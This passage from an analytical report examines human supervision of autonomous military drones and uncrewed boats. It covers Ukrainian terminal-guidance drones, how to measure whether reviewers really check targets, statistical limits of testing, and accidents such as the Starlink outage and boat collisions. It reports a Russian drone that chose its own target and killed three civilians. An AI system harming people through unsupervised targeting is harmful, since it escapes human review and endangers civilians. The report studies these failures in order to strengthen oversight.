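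The evidence is firmer for weapons where human review stops before the weapon reaches its target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a small Ukrainian attack drone, already used by dozens of units, whose software takes control for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, the operator has 18 seconds to notice a mistake and intervene, if the link holds. A user quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* says that the operator may not see a target that the AI detects from a kilometre away. In that case, the operator can approve the target without being able to check it.

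A single approval can also cover many targets. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away. Software then directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. On this account, the person who orders the launch has approved an area and a kind of target, but hasn't reviewed each target. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone has more autonomy in a narrower job, destroying incoming drones without a person approving each intercept.

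These descriptions come mostly from makers, users and analysts, and none measures how well people carry out reviews. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says that humanity is "losing control", according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. But Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the drone with the 500-metre software, told NPR that a human always decides how to use a tool. A human does decide to launch the drone, but his statement is little evidence of human control during the last 18 seconds.

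The argument for keeping human review is that software may respond badly to unexpected events. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary because a drone that develops an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, adds that the software compares images with stored examples and doesn't understand a situation as an operator does.

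In July 2026, a Russian drone with no radio antenna chose its own final target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to a New York Times report relayed by TechRadar. The finding comes from Ukrainian investigators and concerns an enemy weapon. Without a radio link, nobody could have tried to intervene, though it is unclear whether an operator would have prevented the deaths.

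The Cipher Brief recommends keeping human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and letting machines handle urgent defence under human supervision. This is sensible, but urgent decisions that could kill civilians are harder. If a force can't review those in time, it should set tighter limits before launch on what the machine may do.

### Signs that supervision has become a formality

Patriot operations have long required "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, people claimed to meet this requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". A commander in the strait can check her own records to see whether her supervisors are doing more than occupying the station.

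Approval times are the easiest sign of inadequate review to check. If opening a picture and comparing it with two proposed names takes at least 15 seconds, a supervisor who approves after four seconds can't have made the comparison. The record should also show whether he opened the picture. Times that fall from 40 seconds in a calm hour to eight in a surge suggest that he looks less carefully when the queue is longer.

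Refusal rates need more careful interpretation, because a supervisor who hardly ever refuses may simply have very good software. They are useful when compared with the software's error rate. If 10 in 100 proposed names are wrong and the supervisor refuses one of the 100, he has caught at most one error in ten. If only one name in 100 is wrong, the same refusal rate could mean that he catches every error. Where the force uses a veto default, it should also count the objections that arrive after the vehicle has acted.

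Planted test cases provide the most direct evidence of whether supervisors catch the software's mistakes. The force already mixes old software mistakes into the names awaiting confirmation, as practice for its supervisors. A supervisor who catches 90% of mistakes would miss five or more out of 20 only about one time in 23, so a result that poor should be investigated. If several supervisors approve most of the planted mistakes, their approval is not an effective safeguard. Some of the planted cases should appear in busy hours, because a supervisor who catches every mistake in a quiet hour may miss them all during a surge.

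A supervisor can show any of these signs without being lazy. If he has ten minutes to confirm 60 names, he has ten seconds for each, and disciplining him won't give him more time.

The commander can add people, reduce the number of names that need confirmation, or hold names back until somebody has time to look at them. She could also sign an order that lets the software confirm names by itself, which would at least be honest. But she should hold back names that go to the coastguard until somebody has looked at them, even if some ships get away.

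## Testing the arrangement and learning from accidents

The commander in the strait has based much of her plan on guesses, such as needing 90 seconds to make a decision. She can replace them with measurements only by testing the whole force, because parts that work on their own can fail when combined.

In August 2025, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report on internal Navy documents, carried by Marine Link (2026). TechRadar's *A Starlink outage left dozens of unmanned US Navy vessels stranded* reports that the network had already struggled that April with the number of craft using it at once. A trial with one boat would not have revealed this problem. Wilkins's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* quotes the finding that relying on Starlink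 "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

The plans for the strait have the same weakness. If each of the 24 links is down 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 24 are down at a given moment is less than one in a trillion. But if they all run through one satellite network, a single outage of that network cuts all 24.

A test of the whole arrangement includes supervisors at the end of a watch, the orders as staff wrote them, radios under full load and the software version that will be used at sea.

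### From simulation to daily use

The cheapest tests should come first, since they find many faults before anyone risks a boat.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Orders that conflict, and rare combinations such as a surge during jamming | Anything its designers left out |
| Trials with people at real screens and simulated vehicles | How long decisions take, and which mistakes supervisors catch | How real boats, radios and weather behave |
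| Field trials with degraded links | What vehicles do when they lose contact | Rare failures, because there are few runs |
| Exercises across several units | Whether people agree on who holds which vehicle | How the force copes with events outside the script |
| Monitoring in use | Performance among real ships, and against opponents who adapt | Mistakes that nobody notices |

A simulator that treated link failures as independent would never produce the Starlink outage, no matter how many nights it simulated. Someone has to add the shared network to the model, and that usually happens after the first real outage.

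Trials with people may force a change of plan sooner than any other stage. If the commander turns out to need 140 seconds per decision, she can make only 25 an hour instead of the planned 40. Discovering this does little harm while the tankers are simulated.

In the field trials, testers should cut links at the worst moments, such as halfway through a handover, and sometimes all of them at once. They should also stop a boat in another's path. Such trials usually take place in closed waters with safety boats nearby, so testers learn little about how the vehicles behave among ferries and fishing boats.

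An exercise across several units is the first chance to find out whether the senior captain takes over at the right time and whether the island officer knows the captain has done so. But each exercise is expensive, and participants behave better than usual when senior officers are watching, so some problems will appear only in service. The force returns to simulation whenever a fault is found, at any stage, and after every software update.

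### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a boat completes 300 test runs without a failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because a boat that fails rarely may get through 300 runs by luck. The usual calculation finds the rate at which that much luck would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%*

Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the boat fails in no more than about 1% of runs. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit, if there are at least a few dozen.

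One failure in a hundred runs may sound tolerable for a single boat. With 24 vehicles at the same rate, the chance of at least one failure per mission is:

*1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%*

At one mission a night, the force would have a failure about every five nights, or in about 20% of missions. It would need about 1,400 runs without a failure to bring that rate down to 5%.

The 21% figure holds only if the vehicles fail independently, but shared software makes them fail together. If each vehicle has a 1% chance of failing on a mission and failures are independent, three or more of the 24 fail in fewer than one mission in 500. At the other extreme, where every failure comes from a shared fault, all 24 fail in one mission out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. The second force has failures on fewer missions, but when they happen it can lose sight of the whole strait.

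Shared faults also weaken the evidence from the tests. If 24 vehicles go out together each night, they complete 300 runs in 12 or 13 missions. If fog triggers the same fault in all of them, the force has effectively tested only 12 or 13 nights. Even if the fault never appeared in those tests, it could still occur on about one night in five.

The conditions of the runs matter as much as their number. If the links were down in only 30 of the 300 runs, the failure rate without a link could be nearly 10%. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 1.6%. If engineers then repair the fault, the new version has not been tested in any runs. Earlier runs may still provide some evidence if the repair was small, but the testers should have to justify counting them.

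### Measures for the earlier decisions

A vehicle's failure rate doesn't reveal whether the commander divided the work sensibly. Each earlier decision about the force needs its own measure:

| Decision | What to measure | A result that needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| What people reserve | Reserved decisions that software took, or that nobody took in time | Any that software took |
| Who holds authority | Conflicting orders, and minutes when a vehicle had two controllers or none | Any conflicting orders that a vehicle carried out |
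| Who does which part of a task | Time people need to recover after testers switch the software off | Recovery that takes longer than a vehicle can safely wait |
| Vehicles per supervisor | How long a vehicle waits for attention | An average well above 20 seconds |
| Orders for lost links | How often a vehicle does what its order requires after losing contact | A vehicle that keeps a permission it should have given up |
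| Coordination | Ships that two vehicles visited unnecessarily, or that none visited | A rise when links are poor |
| Trust | How often supervisors follow the software when it is right and when it is wrong | The same rate for both |
| Supervision | Time from event to decision | More than one decision in 20 taking over four minutes |

The last measure is easy to get wrong. Suppose a tanker goes silent at 21:00, a boat detects this at 21:06, and the commander decides what to do at 21:08. Her records show that she decided in two minutes, but the whole arrangement took eight minutes to respond. Testers need an independent record of when the tanker went silent, which is simple to get in a simulation and possible at sea if they hire the tanker.

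The force also needs a comparison, which it could get by running the same exercise with only the two ships and counting how many silent vessels they find. If they find nearly as many without the 24 uncrewed vehicles, the vehicles add little to the search, even if every result in the table is good.

### Creech and Emerald Flag

The US Air Force is trying to combine testing with ordinary military exercises. Its Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the new uncrewed jets, ran the July 2026 exercise with the YFQ-44A at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Military Embedded Systems reported that the unit serviced the aircraft and checked how many people and how much equipment it would need at dispersed sites. The jets also flew near crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios.

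The Air Force's operational test centre observed the exercise under a new rapid process. Its commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, told MeriTalk that testers can use troop-run exercises to gather data for fielding decisions much earlier than usual. This is sensible, provided the testers can also ask for difficult cases. For example, a unit that wants to finish its planned flights has little reason to cut its own links halfway through.

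The published accounts mention "multiple sorties" without giving a number, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. They also describe the work of ground crews in more detail than any decisions about command.

Emerald Flag, in Florida, should test more of the arrangement. The Air Force's 96th Test Wing has led these exercises since 2020, and this is the first large one for the service's own uncrewed jets. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit said in September that the jets would join older and newer crewed fighters in a small offensive operation and demonstrate the whole chain of steps live for the first time. No results are out yet, as the aircraft left Creech only in early December. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) suggests that planning the roughly 1,785-mile flight, which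 would have needed clearances from the civil aviation authorities, may prove as important as the exercise itself.

Bartlett expects intangible gains such as trust in the aircraft to be as valuable as learning whether the radio works. But a few good flights can produce more trust than they justify. If the four jets flew five sorties each without a failure, their true failure rate could still be nearly 14%.

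Another uncrewed jet, Boeing's MQ-28, had already flown in a large exercise, Valiant Shield, in June and July. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* reports Boeing's claim that it has proved the aircraft "combat capable" and lists the many other types of aircraft that flew beside it. The list does not show how many of them gave the MQ-28 instructions or how it responded to them.

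### What failed in the accidents

Accidents have provided more detail than the exercises. On 23 June 2025, as a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a California harbour, the uncrewed boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command", held a safety stand-down and added safety procedures, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

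The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* attributes the command to a human participant. The Navy didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible. Either way, the failure was in the permissions, because a boat under tow shouldn't accept an order from anyone to start its engine until somebody on the spot has confirmed that the towline is off. The force in the strait can add that rule to its orders, then test it by deliberately sending a start command to a towed boat with its propeller removed.

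A few weeks later, in July, a Saronic boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix its software, a BlackSea boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, reported it in *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (Dawn, 2025). A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The companies and the Navy declined to comment.

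If that source is right, the collision resulted from a problem in the connection between products from different companies, each of which could have passed its own tests. The Pentagon's innovation unit afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The pause doesn't establish that the company's software was at fault, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

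The public accounts of the collision also leave open why one boat kept coming at high speed after people knew the other had stalled. Perhaps nobody had the authority to stop every boat at once, or nobody thought of it, or the order didn't arrive. In the strait, headquarters can order all eight boats to stop, but the local supervisors can stop only their own. The first person to see a stalled boat should be able to stop every boat near it.

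The shared link failed in the Starlink outage, and the boats drifted for an hour. They may have been following their instructions, in which case only the link failed. Drifting would be acceptable in an empty test area but dangerous in a shipping lane. A second kind of link would help only if it didn't depend on the same satellites.

Another Navy exercise ended with personnel towing uncrewed boats to shore until nine in the morning. The boats relied on Anduril's Lattice software, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Four sailors later wrote that company representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The sailors' complaint is about who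 approves a configuration. If a force leaves that approval to the supplier, it has no check of its own when the supplier is wrong.

The clearest accident of 2026 had a more ordinary cause, an autopilot fault. On 6 April a YFQ-42A, one of the two types of uncrewed jet at Emerald Flag, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. The aviation writer Matt Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that its maker, General Atomics, traced the crash to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and that flights resumed after software changes. The autopilot was a new design for this prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

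Here the vehicle itself failed, and testing a single aircraft is the right way to look for such a fault. People may still have contributed. If the autopilot used weights that someone entered on the ground, the investigation should also cover the form and the person who checked it. For the other accidents, testing one boat alone would probably have revealed little, except perhaps that a boat under tow would start when ordered to.

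### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose an uncrewed boat in the strait leaves its post to follow a tanker and runs into a fishing boat. The position record will show investigators the uncrewed boat's route but not why it left its post, so the force also needs a decision log that records each choice and the reasons for it.

| The investigator's question | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Who or what decided? | The person's name or the software version, the station in control and the handover number |
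| On which information? | The tracks, with their original sensors and ages, the chart version and a copy of the supervisor's screen |
| Under which permission? | The order, the line that allowed the action, and its expiry time |
| What were the alternatives? | The options that the software rejected, the questions it sent and any answers that came late |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | The last acknowledged message, the alarms, and who had permission to stop the boat |

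The copy of the screen matters because a supervisor can't act on data his display left out. Voice recordings matter too, since the mistaken report aboard the Vincennes reached the captain by voice.

The log must also record when a decision was needed but nobody made one. If a request for permission expired while the supervisor was dealing with another boat, an ordinary log would contain nothing because no action followed, yet that request may explain the collision. The log must also record who sent each command as well as when, which would have answered DefenseScoop's question about the boat under tow.

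When sites lose contact, their clocks can drift apart. If the boat's clock is 30 seconds behind the island's, investigators may be unable to tell from the two logs whether the order to stop arrived before or after the collision. Numbering every message shows the order even when the times are wrong. The boat should keep its log in a container that survives sinking and copy the essential entries to headquarters whenever it has a link.

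Storing everything would be expensive, mainly because of the video. The 24 vehicles can record 1,440 minutes of video an hour. If the force keeps one minute before and one minute after each event, it stores 120 minutes in a surge hour, a twelfth of the total. It should also keep some video from other times, because ships the software misses don't create events.

A force can test its log after an exercise by giving it to an officer who wasn't there, asking her to reconstruct ten decisions, and comparing her answers with what the observers saw. If she can't tell whether a person or the software turned the boat, an inquiry won't be able to either. The force must also be able to read the log without the supplier's help, because the supplier may be under investigation.

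After the inquiry, the accident should become a simulator test that every later version of the system has to pass. Near misses should too, and there will be many more of them. People will stop reporting near misses if each report brings a reprimand, so the commander should punish people only for recklessness or for hiding what happened.

### Faster fielding or fuller testing

There is a good argument for fielding these vehicles sooner, because testing can take longer than the time between software updates. At five runs a day, 300 runs take 60 days. If the supplier updates the software every month, the testers never finish testing the current version, and the troops get either old software or none. Some lessons also come only from use, such as how fishermen behave around an uncrewed boat. TX Hammes, an Atlantic Council fellow, described the Navy to Reuters as a system used to "taking years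 to make a decision".

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, says that including operators among the buyers lets the service "trade operational risk with acquisition risk in real-time". He was describing a trial in April 2026 in which airmen ran the YFQ-44A from a rugged laptop, according to Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril’s semiautonomous combat drone*. Maintainers with a couple of days' training prepared it for its next flight. Operators do notice things that engineers miss, but the two risks fall on different people. A delay or a wasted purchase costs the programme money, while a fault in service may injure whoever is near the machine, like the captain of the support boat.

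Fuller testing matters most when the force is about to buy in quantity, because a shared fault then spreads to every unit. The Air Force ordered both types of jet into production before either had flown in a large exercise, and it wants at least 500 such aircraft by 2032. Software is easier to replace than airframes, which reduces the risk, but replacing it won't help if pilots in the exercise can't direct two jets while flying their own.

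Experience in service is also weaker evidence than its supporters think, because a year without a reported failure may only mean that nobody checked the ships the boats passed over.

The Navy has moved quickly since the accidents. In a live-fire exercise off Hawaii in July 2026, it used the type of BlackSea boat that had reportedly hit the Saronic one, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Earlier that month, US forces had used Saronic's Corsair in combat. The faults may well have been repaired by then, but the public evidence shows only that the boats were in use. Sarah Weinstein, who commands the BlackSea boats' division, said that they were designed for a limited set of tasks and now also do escort and surveillance. Tests of the boats on their original tasks are poor evidence of how well they will perform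 these added ones.

For the force in the strait, the choice is easier if the commander decides on each permission separately. After the field trials, the boats can start patrolling in open water by day, with a person approving every departure from the route. They may leave their posts without approval after 300 clean runs with the link down, spread over enough nights to include fog and heavy traffic. An update that changes how they steer or choose tasks suspends that permission until the new version meets the same standard. The commander signs each extension, because otherwise a busy supervisor who needs one more boat at night will extend the permission himself.
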